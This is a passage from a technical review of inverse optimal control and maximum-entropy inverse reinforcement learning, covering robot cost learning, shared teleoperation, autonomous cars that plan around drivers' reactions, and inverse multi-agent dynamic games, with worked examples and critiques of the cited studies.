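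Their first test checked whether the method could recover when a cost is active. They generated three optimal motions of a simulated seven-joint arm whose hand had to be near a target between time steps 25 and 30 of 50. The method found the right period whether it used a separate weight for each time step, 30 overlapping basis functions, or a single Gaussian profile in time. The Gaussian version has only three parameters, but its fit is not convex and needed several restarts.

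The second task was to slide a box across a table with a two-fingered hand. The method had to learn 537 parameters from three synthetic demonstrations, for features such as the position of the box relative to its target and of each finger relative to the box. The learned cost produced motions for new starting positions and targets. For comparison, Englert and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly tried random sets of weights, planned a motion for each, and moved towards the weights whose motions came closest to the demonstrations.

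| Method | Squared error of the planned motion | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse KKT | 0.00021 | 49 seconds |
| Random search | 0.00542 | about 2 hours |

The random search did worse even though it minimised this error, which suggests that it stopped at poor weights. But the demonstrations were synthetic, and the planned motions only had to be geometrically realistic, because no physics simulator checked whether the box would slide that way.

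In the third test, a PR2 robot opened a real door after two demonstrations in which a person guided its arm. The fit selected the gripper's position and orientation relative to the handle before and after unlocking, its orientation during the opening, and the final state of the door. The robot could then open the door from other starting positions and to other angles. The test shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not how reliably, because Englert and colleagues do not give a success rate.

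### Costs that are not linear in the features

If no list of features is good enough, the cost can be a flexible function of simple measurements. Levine and Koltun use a Gaussian process, a method that infers a smooth function from its values at selected points. They place these points on the demonstrations and learn the values there. In terms of costs, the function for a list of measurements f is

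C(f) = Σ αᵢ k(f, fᵢ), with k(f, fᵢ) = β exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(fⱼ − fᵢⱼ)²)

where fᵢ is the ith selected point and the αᵢ follow from the learned values. The fit also learns the λⱼ, which set how quickly the cost changes with each measurement, and a prior pushes many of them towards zero. All derivatives exist, so the Laplace approximation still applies.

Only the Gaussian process could learn the cost of a simulated two-link arm when the only measurements of the arm's state were the two coordinates of its tip. The true cost had the same central dip and four humps as in the navigation test. A linear cost is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, which forms a tilted plane, so it cannot represent this shape even with unlimited data. The result therefore shows the value of a flexible cost, not a weakness in how the linear methods treat Z.

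A more flexible cost function can need more demonstrations. On the navigation task, the linear version with 25 Gaussian bumps needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process because its features already suited the true cost. The Gaussian process also relies on its smoothness assumption away from the data. A selected point's influence falls to about 1% at a distance of three length scales. The learned part of the cost therefore returns to zero far from all demonstrations, whether the place is safe, like an empty table, or dangerous, like a hot stove.

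*Guided Cost Learning* uses a neural network, which turns the state into a list of learned features y. The cost is

c(x,u) = |Ay + b|² + w_u|u|²

where the fit learns A, b and the network, while the researcher fixes the weight w_u on torque. The network starts as the identity function, so learning begins with a cost that is quadratic in the state. For the peg task, this cost has about 16,000 parameters, and 20 demonstrations of 100 time steps provide 2,000 recorded states, many of them nearly the same. Two penalties keep such a fit from following every accident in the recordings.

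One penalty term discourages abrupt changes in the rate at which the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. It sums the squares of (cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁), where cₜ is the cost at time step t. For successive costs of 10, 8, 9 and 4, the changes are −2, 1 and −5, so the penalty is 3² + (−6)² = 45. A steady fall from 10 to 4 in steps of 2 has no penalty.

The other is meant to make the cost fall at every step of a demonstration. The printed formula is max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)², which penalises only rises of more than 1, so the rise from 8 to 9 has no penalty. Changing −1 to +1 would penalise any step where the cost fell by less than 1 and give the rise from 8 to 9 a penalty of 4, so the printed sign may be a mistake.

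On simulated reaching and peg insertion, the smoothness penalty improved the results in all four settings, and without it the robot failed to insert the peg. The falling-cost penalty helped in three of the four. Both penalties encode assumptions about the task. The assumption of a falling cost fails for stirring a pot, because the person stirring returns to the same state repeatedly, and a cost that depends only on the state cannot be lower at each return.

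The network removed the need to design features, but it required trials on the robot and, for pouring, features that another network had learned from camera images. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from the pixels but found the problem too underdetermined. With 20 or 30 demonstrations, a few well-chosen features are probably safer for a task that people understand well. A network is more attractive for a task like pouring, where a cost quadratic in the state never succeeded.

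### When a feature is missing

If the cost leaves out something a person cares about, the estimated weights on the other features change. Let y be the wrist's sideways displacement in centimetres, and suppose the true cost is y² + (y − 3)². The first term keeps the wrist on its path and the second keeps it away from a laptop. Under the maximum entropy model, the person's motions have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the mean of y² is 2.5. A researcher who includes only the first term has to choose θ so that the cost θy² gives the same mean of y², which makes θ 0.2 instead of 1.

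The person now seems to care only a fifth as much about the path. A consistent preference also appears as randomness in the fitted model, which predicts that half of all motions pass on the laptop's side of the path. The true figure is about 0.1%.

Such errors can often be detected by comparing an unused feature's average under the fitted model with its average in the demonstrations. The first minus the second is the likelihood's gradient for that feature, just as it is for features already in the cost. In this example, the average of y is 0 under the model and 1.5 in the demonstrations, so adding y as a feature would improve the fit. It would also recover the true cost up to a constant. The check works only for features that someone thinks of trying, and a better fit does not prove that the new feature is the real cause, because any measurement that varies with the distance from the laptop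 would also improve the fit.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a test of this kind on real drivers. It used 153 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, 100 for learning and 53 for testing, and fitted a linear cost with and without a term for courtesy to other drivers. The cost with the courtesy term reproduced human driving better. The separate test set matters because adding a feature can always improve the likelihood of the demonstrations used for fitting. But all the lane changes came from one stretch of motorway, and the term might partly reflect ordinary caution rather than courtesy.

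### Discounting similar trajectories

Even with the right features, an option gains probability in the maximum entropy model simply by having more trajectories, as the lane changes did in the example of the driving planner. With one path past an obstacle on the left and three almost identical ones on the right, all equal in cost, the left gets only 25%. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, consider this unreasonable and propose to discount each trajectory by the number of similar ones:

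p(τ) ∝ exp(−C(τ)) / ∫ s(τ,τ′) dτ′

The similarity s is a Gaussian function of the distance between the two trajectories' features. In the example, each path on the right has a total similarity of about three, so the right and left each get about 50% again.

The correction can change the learned weights greatly. If the Gaussian is narrow, dividing by the similarity total cancels the effect of how many trajectories share a feature value, so all feature values become equally likely before the cost applies. Wu and colleagues' resampling had nearly the same effect. Suppose the only feature is total squared torque, summed over 700 torque values, and it averages 100 in the demonstrations. The ordinary maximum entropy weight is 700/(2 × 100) = 3.5, while the corrected model gives 1/100 = 0.01. The corrected weight no longer depends on the number of torque values in the recording, but it depends on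 the choice and scaling of the features, because these define which trajectories count as similar.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to choose among routes drawn on a grid. A control group saw one route on the left and an equally short one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group of 37 people saw three similar routes on the right.

| Source | Share choosing the left route |
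|---|---|
| Observed | 41% |
| Prediction without the correction | 23% |
| Prediction with the correction | 47.5% |

The observed share differs significantly from the uncorrected prediction but not from the corrected one. However, both predictions rely on the control group's 47.5%, which came from only about 40 people, and the significance test assumes this number is exact. With its uncertainty included, the gap to the uncorrected prediction is a little under two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. People also chose from a short menu of drawings, where they could see that three options were alike, whereas someone moving an arm through a continuous space has no such menu.

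In simulated grid worlds, each model inferred preferences better when the demonstrations came from that model. The correction therefore helps if people behave as it assumes, and does harm if they don't. The correction still helped when the simulated people judged similarity partly by features unknown to the robot. Bobu and colleagues caution that if such hidden features made every option look different, people would choose as the uncorrected model predicts.

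They also recorded 12 people who guided a seven-joint arm carrying a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from the person's body. For each demonstration, Bobu and colleagues inferred the preferences with ten different sets of sampled trajectories and measured how much the answers disagreed. On the laptop task, the correction made the answers more consistent when each set had 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but made no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When the demonstrations of all 12 people were combined, the correction made the answers less consistent if the sets were small. Bobu and colleagues suggest that without the correction, a few demonstrations in sparsely sampled regions dominate the fit, and these give similar answers each time. The people's true preferences were unknown, so this test measures only whether the answers were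 consistent, not whether they were correct.

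## Several people or robots acting together (since 2013)

Most of the demonstrators so far acted alone. The main exception was the pedestrians in the Freiburg model, who shared a single cost. A robot that works with someone has to revise its predictions while that person moves, often within a second. The Laplace approximation suits this because it needs only one trajectory and the curvature around it, whereas a sampler may need thousands of trajectories. Researchers first used the approximation for one person next to a robot, and later for groups in which everyone has their own cost.

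### Guessing what a teleoperator wants

Steering a robot arm from a distance is tedious because the interface is imprecise. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) had the robot guess which object the user wanted and help with the motion. Let S be the start of the movement, U the posture that the user currently commands, and G a possible goal. The goal probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, as they did for hand movements. They require the integral of exp(−cost) over all motions from U to G, written Z_G(U→G), and the same integral from S, and both are expensive to compute for an arm with many joints. The rest of the movement hasn't happened yet, so there is no demonstration to expand around. Dragan and Srinivasa instead expand the cost around the cheapest way to finish:

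Z_G(U→G) ≈ exp(−C*_G(U→G)) · √((2π)ᵏ/det H)

Here C* is the lowest cost and k the number of free variables. (Their combined formula has the determinants of the two Hessians the wrong way up, so it is safer to start from this one.) If the cost is quadratic with the same curvature for every goal, the determinants cancel when the goals are compared. The goal probabilities are then

P(G | S→U) ∝ P(G) · exp(C*_G(S→G) − C_G(S→U) − C*_G(U→G))

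The exponent is minus the extra cost of reaching G by the path taken so far. Suppose a hand has moved 20 centimetres in a straight line. One bottle is 15 centimetres from the hand and 25 from the start, and another is 20 from the hand and 40 from the start. Reaching the nearer bottle would now involve a detour of 10 centimetres, whereas the farther bottle is straight ahead. At a cost of 0.2 per centimetre and with equal priors, the farther bottle has a probability of 88%. A predictor based only on current distance would give the nearer bottle the higher probability.

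In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the robot moves to (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input and P is the posture the robot predicts the user wants next. With α = 0.5 and a correct prediction, this halves the user's error. Dragan and Srinivasa tested the method with eight people, who controlled a robot arm by moving their own bodies. There were always two objects to grasp, and the goal was the farther one. People preferred strong assistance on hard tasks and disagreed about it on easy ones. They conclude that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

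Here the robot assumed that people minimise path length in joint angles, and inferred only the goal rather than learning a cost. A robot that commits to one goal also misses chances to help when two goals are about equally likely but lie in the same direction. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration*, instead minimise the expected remaining cost over all the goals. Their method reached goals faster and with less user input than methods that first predict a goal and then act on it.

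### A car that plans for the driver's reaction

A self-driving car that treats other cars as moving obstacles will wait a long time to merge into dense traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, let the car take into account that a human driver will respond to it. In terms of costs, the driver's response to the car's plan u_R and the car's choice of plan are

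u_H*(u_R) = argmin C_H(u_R, u_H), minimised over u_H

u_R* = argmin C_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)), minimised over u_R

The driver's cost C_H comes from recorded driving, fitted with Levine and Koltun's Laplace likelihood. To improve its plan by gradient steps, the car needs the rate at which the driver's response changes. Differentiating the condition that the slope of C_H is zero gives

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²C_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²C_H/∂u_H∂u_R

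The ratio of the learned weights directly affects safety. Suppose a driver likes a gap of 10 metres and the car merges 6 metres ahead. If braking widens the gap by b metres and the driver minimises the cost b² + w(4 − b)², then b = 4w/(1 + w). With w = 1, the gap grows to 8 metres. With w = 0.25, it grows to only 6.8 metres, so a car that relied on w = 1 when the true value was 0.25 has cut in too close.

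The optimisation produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged ahead of a driver because its model predicted that the driver would brake, blocked two lanes to make someone move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to let a person go first. Sadigh and colleagues' user study suggests that the car can cause the reactions it plans for. The result supports the predicted direction of people's responses, but many different cost functions could predict the same direction.

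The model also assumes that the driver knows the car's whole plan over the planning horizon, whereas actual drivers have to guess it. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) describes the assumed interaction as a game in which players take turns and announce their actions, and notes that the fit treats the other cars as obstacles that do not react. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to a car's uncertainty about the driver, so that the car can also act to find out how the driver responds, for instance by edging towards their lane.

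### Learning from a push

If a robot carries a mug too high above a table, a person may push its arm down. Most controllers treat the push as a disturbance and return to the old path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, use it as evidence about the robot's cost function instead:

1. Turn the push into a complete trajectory, τ_H = τ_R + μA⁻¹U. Here τ_R is the current plan, U is the force now and zero at all other times, and A penalises acceleration, so the change spreads smoothly along the path.
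2. Give τ_H a probability proportional to exp(−θ·f(τ_H) − λ|τ_H − τ_R|²). The second term stands for the person's effort.
3. Approximate the normalising constant by the value of the exponential at τ_R, which is the best trajectory under the current weights.
4. Change the weights to θ + α(f(τ_R) − f(τ_H)), where α is a step size, and plan the rest of the motion again.

The person's effort drops out of step 4 because it does not depend on the weights. If the push lowers the mug's average height from 0.6 to 0.4 metres and α is 5, the weight on height rises by 1. Step 3 leaves out the determinant of the Hessian, so the update is the same as with a single most likely trajectory and has the same problem with the scale of the weights. The update also changes the weight of every feature that the push affected. If lowering the mug also brings it closer to a laptop, the robot puts less weight on keeping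 the mug away from the laptop, whether or not the person wanted that.

In the user study, a seven-joint arm began with a wrong cost function on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues showed participants the motion they were supposed to obtain. On all three tasks, people pushed less and for less time when the robot learned than when it returned to its old path. This shows that the robot can pick up a preference during a 15-second motion, but it is weaker evidence about people's own preferences, because the researchers chose the goal. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) continues this work on learning from corrections during a task.

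### From an optimum to an equilibrium

All three applications explain the behaviour of only one person. If two people act and each has their own cost, usually no single trajectory is best for both. The natural replacement for an optimum is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody can lower their own expected cost by changing only their own policy.

Suppose two people carry a table that is x centimetres off its intended path. They shift it by u₁ and u₂, so its new offset is x′ = x + u₁ + u₂. Each person's cost is (x′)² plus the square of their own shift. If each minimises their own cost, setting the derivatives to zero gives u₁ = u₂ = −x/3. If they minimised the sum of their costs, both shifts would be −0.4x. Each person does less in the first case because neither counts the benefit to the other.

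Suppose a researcher sees only the average shift of −x/3 and wants to find the weight on effort, with the weight on distance set to 1.

| Assumption behind the fit | Inferred effort weight |
|---|---|
| The person works alone | 2 |
| The two minimise the sum of their costs | 2 |
| Each minimises their own cost, given the other's shift | 1 (correct) |

Both wrong assumptions make the people look twice as averse to effort as they are.

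With more steps, it also matters whether people can react to one another. Suppose there are two shifts left, and distance has a cost before each shift and at the end. If both people commit to their plans at the start, each person's first shift is −0.364x. If both can react to the result of the first shifts, it is −0.355x, because each knows that the other will help correct any remaining error. The slope of a person's cost therefore includes the effect of their action on what others do later.

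### Three kinds of game (2019)

*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) covers cooperative, open-loop and feedback games. In the cooperative game, the players minimise the sum of their costs. In the open-loop game, they commit to their actions at the start, and in the feedback game they react to the current state.

For the feedback game, Inga and colleagues assume that the other players' control laws are known or can be estimated, for instance by regressing actions on states. They substitute these laws into the dynamics, which makes the other players part of the system that each player controls. In the table example, one person's dynamics become x′ = x − x/3 + u. This leaves a one-person problem, which they solve with Levine and Koltun's approximation. They prove that each fit reproduces the expected costs under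 its assumed model, although with the Laplace approximation this holds exactly only for quadratic costs or exactly optimal data.

Their test was a simulated ball on a beam that two players tilt. One mainly wanted the ball in the centre, and the other mainly wanted the beam level. The effort weights match the true ones exactly in every fit, probably because they set the scale, so the table leaves them out.

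| Game and player | | Ball position | Ball speed | Beam angle | Beam rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop, player 1 | true | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | learned | 19.7 | 0.92 | 2.35 | 0.64 |
| Open loop, player 2 | true | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| | learned | 1.03 | 1.01 | 9.97 | 1.03 |
| Cooperative, sum of both | true | 21 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| | learned | 20.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

In the open-loop game, the method recovered the large weights well. In the cooperative game, it cannot determine each player's weights, because only their sum affects the behaviour, and it divided the weights on shared features almost equally between the players. Inga and colleagues consider the sum close to the true one, but the weight on the beam angle is about a ninth of its true value. The predicted motion was still within about 1% of the recorded motion, so accurate prediction here is poor evidence that the recovered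 cost function is accurate.

In a linear version of the feedback game, the method again predicted the states to within about 1% but estimated player 1's weight on the beam angle as −0.375 instead of 1. The feedback method was also sensitive to measurement noise. With noise at a hundredth of the signal's power, its largest error in the players' actions was 38% of the largest action, compared with less than 2% in the cooperative game. Errors in the estimated control laws carry over into the dynamics used in the next step of the fit.

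### Separate costs and independent choices (2020)

Muench and colleagues do not need the control laws in advance. They extend the Laplace method to two agents who choose at the same time. Each agent knows the current state and the other's policy, but not the action that the other is about to take. In terms of costs,

Q₁(x,u₁) = E[c₁(x,u₁,u₂) + V₁(x′)], averaged over u₂ drawn from agent 2's policy

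and agent 1 chooses with a probability density proportional to exp(−Q₁). The equations for agent 2 are the same with the numbers exchanged, so each policy depends on the other. Around a recorded trajectory, Muench and colleagues linearise the dynamics and replace both costs by quadratics. The two average actions at each time step then follow from one set of linear equations, and a backward pass gives both policies. The fit changes the weights to make the recorded actions of both agents more probable.

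In Muench and colleagues' main test, two agents walked towards a common point over 14 time steps. Each agent's cost function had weights on distance from the point, effort, and the squared sum of the two agents' actions, which is lowest when they make opposite movements. The researchers generated 2,000 trajectories for each fit.

| How the data arose | Method | True weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
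| Independent choices, same cost for both | two-agent | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 |
| One controller moves both agents | two-agent | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.1, 0.5, 1.6 |
| Independent choices, agent with cost A | two-agent | 0.4, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 1.5, 2.5 |
| | single-agent | 0.4, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 1.03, 1.95 |
| Independent choices, agent with cost B | two-agent | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 |
| | single-agent | 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.12, 0.72, 2.05 |

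In the second row, a single controller moves both agents, but the fit assumes that they choose independently. A joint controller can let one agent's deviation cancel the other's. The correlation between their actions was −0.7, which by itself raises each agent's variance by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.7²), or about 2. The two-agent method attributes this extra variance to carelessness and roughly halves the weights. The shared-cost pedestrian model assumes joint control, so it makes more sense for companions who can anticipate one another than for strangers.

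The single-agent method makes a different mistake by treating the other agent's path as known in advance, so a surprise caused by one agent looks like an error by the other. A one-step version of the test, without the distance term, shows roughly how large this effect is. If only the overall scale of the weights can change, it should shrink to 0.72 of its true value for cost A and 0.64 for cost B. In the actual fits, the individual weights shrank to between 0.61 and 0.78 of their true values. They shrank unequally, so the learned trade-offs are also wrong.

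Because the same model generated the data, these results show that the method recovers costs when its assumptions hold exactly. Muench and colleagues left real traffic to future work. They also simulated a pedestrian and a car at a zebra crossing, where they set the costs by hand and only predicted behaviour. A pedestrian who also valued the car's progress hurried at first to make room for it. The method's average paths were close to those from a solution on a grid, but they depended somewhat on where the search began. Compared with the grid solution, the method also underestimated how much the car's movement varied.

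The prediction took 0.5 seconds for one starting trajectory and 0.6 seconds for a hundred at once, so a car could try many starting trajectories. However, Muench and colleagues point out that their solutions are not Nash equilibria. The method checks only small changes, so an agent might do better with a quite different manoeuvre.

### Equilibria with entropy (2021)

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, give this kind of behaviour a formal definition for any number of agents. In what they call an entropic cost equilibrium, every agent's policy has a density proportional to exp(−Q), with Q averaged over what the others may do. They relate it to a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent minimises its expected cost minus the entropy of its own policy. (Their definition of Q leaves out the entropy of later actions, which the equivalence needs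 unless that entropy is the same in every state.)

For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the solution is exact. Each policy is Gaussian, with mean −Kᵢx if the costs have no linear terms and covariance ½Hᵢ⁻¹, where Hᵢ = Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ as in the one-person problem. The gains satisfy

HᵢKᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢ(sum of BⱼKⱼ over the other agents) = BᵢᵀPᵢA

The second term on the left is new. For the table, the equation is 2K + K = 1, which gives the shift of x/3 again.

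For other problems, Mehr and colleagues start from an initial trajectory, linearise the dynamics, approximate every cost by a quadratic and solve the resulting game. They take a small step towards the solution and repeat until the trajectory stops changing. To learn the weights, they sample trajectories from this approximate equilibrium, compare one agent's average features with the demonstrations, and adjust that agent's weights. They compute a new equilibrium before moving to the next agent, because a change in one agent's cost changes everyone's behaviour. For one agent with the others' policies fixed, each update follows the gradient of the likelihood. In the full game the other policies change too, so the likelihood is not guaranteed to rise.

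The agents know the dynamics and one another's policies, but not one another's next actions. The researcher needs only the recordings and the dynamics. By contrast, Mehr and colleagues say that Inga and colleagues' method assumes known control laws and leaves out the coupling between agents when computing the probability of a trajectory.

In the first test, two or three simulated agents crossed paths on the way to their goals, and the learner received 200 demonstrations. Each feature was scored by the relative entropy between its distributions under the true and learned costs, so lower is better. With two agents in one new scene, the new method scored 0.04 on the first agent's closeness to the other, compared with 1.77 for a single-agent Laplace fit. With three agents, the single-agent fit did slightly better on effort in one of the two scenes but worse on everything else. The same equilibrium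 solver had generated the demonstrations, which favours the new method. Mehr and colleagues also cut the trajectories into shorter pieces for the single-agent fit, because their implementation was slow on long ones, and this may have worsened its results.

The second test used 87 recordings of cars merging at one motorway ramp in China. The merging car and the car behind it were the players, and the car in front counted as an obstacle. The third method in the table is the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car. Mehr and colleagues fitted its parameters to the same data.

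| | Recorded | Game | Single-agent Laplace | Intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.88 |
| Speed of following car (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Distance to car in front (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 8.04 | 7.95 |
| Distance to following car (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 7.01 | 6.84 |

The game predicted positions over five seconds better than the single-agent fit and about as well as the driver model. But its error for the distance between the two players was the largest of the three, 1.3 metres compared with 0.4 for the single-agent fit. That distance should show most clearly whether the model captures the interaction. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are simply more uncertain. They also appear to have tested the costs on the same merges used to learn them. The true costs are unknown, so the traffic result concerns only prediction.

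Research on games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs has continued, some of it without the maximum entropy model. Martirosyan and Cao's *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds a cost function for every player when the dynamics are known. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) studies continuous-time games in which the noise depends on the state and the actions, as it does in human movement.

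### Another equilibrium or another cost

A game can have several equilibria, and each can act as a separate mode. A model can compute the probabilities of two routes from their costs, but the conditions for an equilibrium do not determine which equilibrium people will choose. *MPOGames* (2022) uses the same entropy-regularised objective for games with several modes and incomplete observations. A method that linearises around one trajectory normally finds only the equilibrium nearest to its starting point.

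Two drivers, A and B, are approaching a merge and have the same preferred arrival time. If A arrives a seconds after that time and B arrives b seconds after it, A's cost is a² + 10 exp(−(a − b)²/2) and B's is b² + 10 exp(−(a − b)²/2). There are two equilibria. In one, A arrives 1.07 seconds early and B arrives 1.07 seconds late, and in the other their times are swapped.

Suppose A goes first in seven of ten merges and second in three, and is 0.43 seconds early on average. A researcher adds a term ca to A's cost to capture any preference for arriving early or late, and uses a solver that always starts with A in front. To match the average, c has to be −2.1, although its true value is zero. A now seems to prefer arriving late, and the model predicts that A will be 0.43 seconds early, which happened in none of the ten merges.

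A fit that expands around each recorded merge, like Muench and colleagues', would avoid this error because both arrangements are equilibria of the same cost with c = 0. A robot that predicts one equilibrium and updates the cost after each surprise would still make the error. If A gives way once, the robot may infer that A is a cautious driver and push in at the next merge, when A goes first again.

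The timing within each arrangement can help separate the two explanations. A driver with c = −2.1 would be 0.43 seconds early when going first and 1.7 seconds late when going second, whereas a driver with no such preference would be off by 1.07 seconds either way. A robot car could therefore let A go first in some merges and go first itself in others, and compare A's timing before changing the cost.
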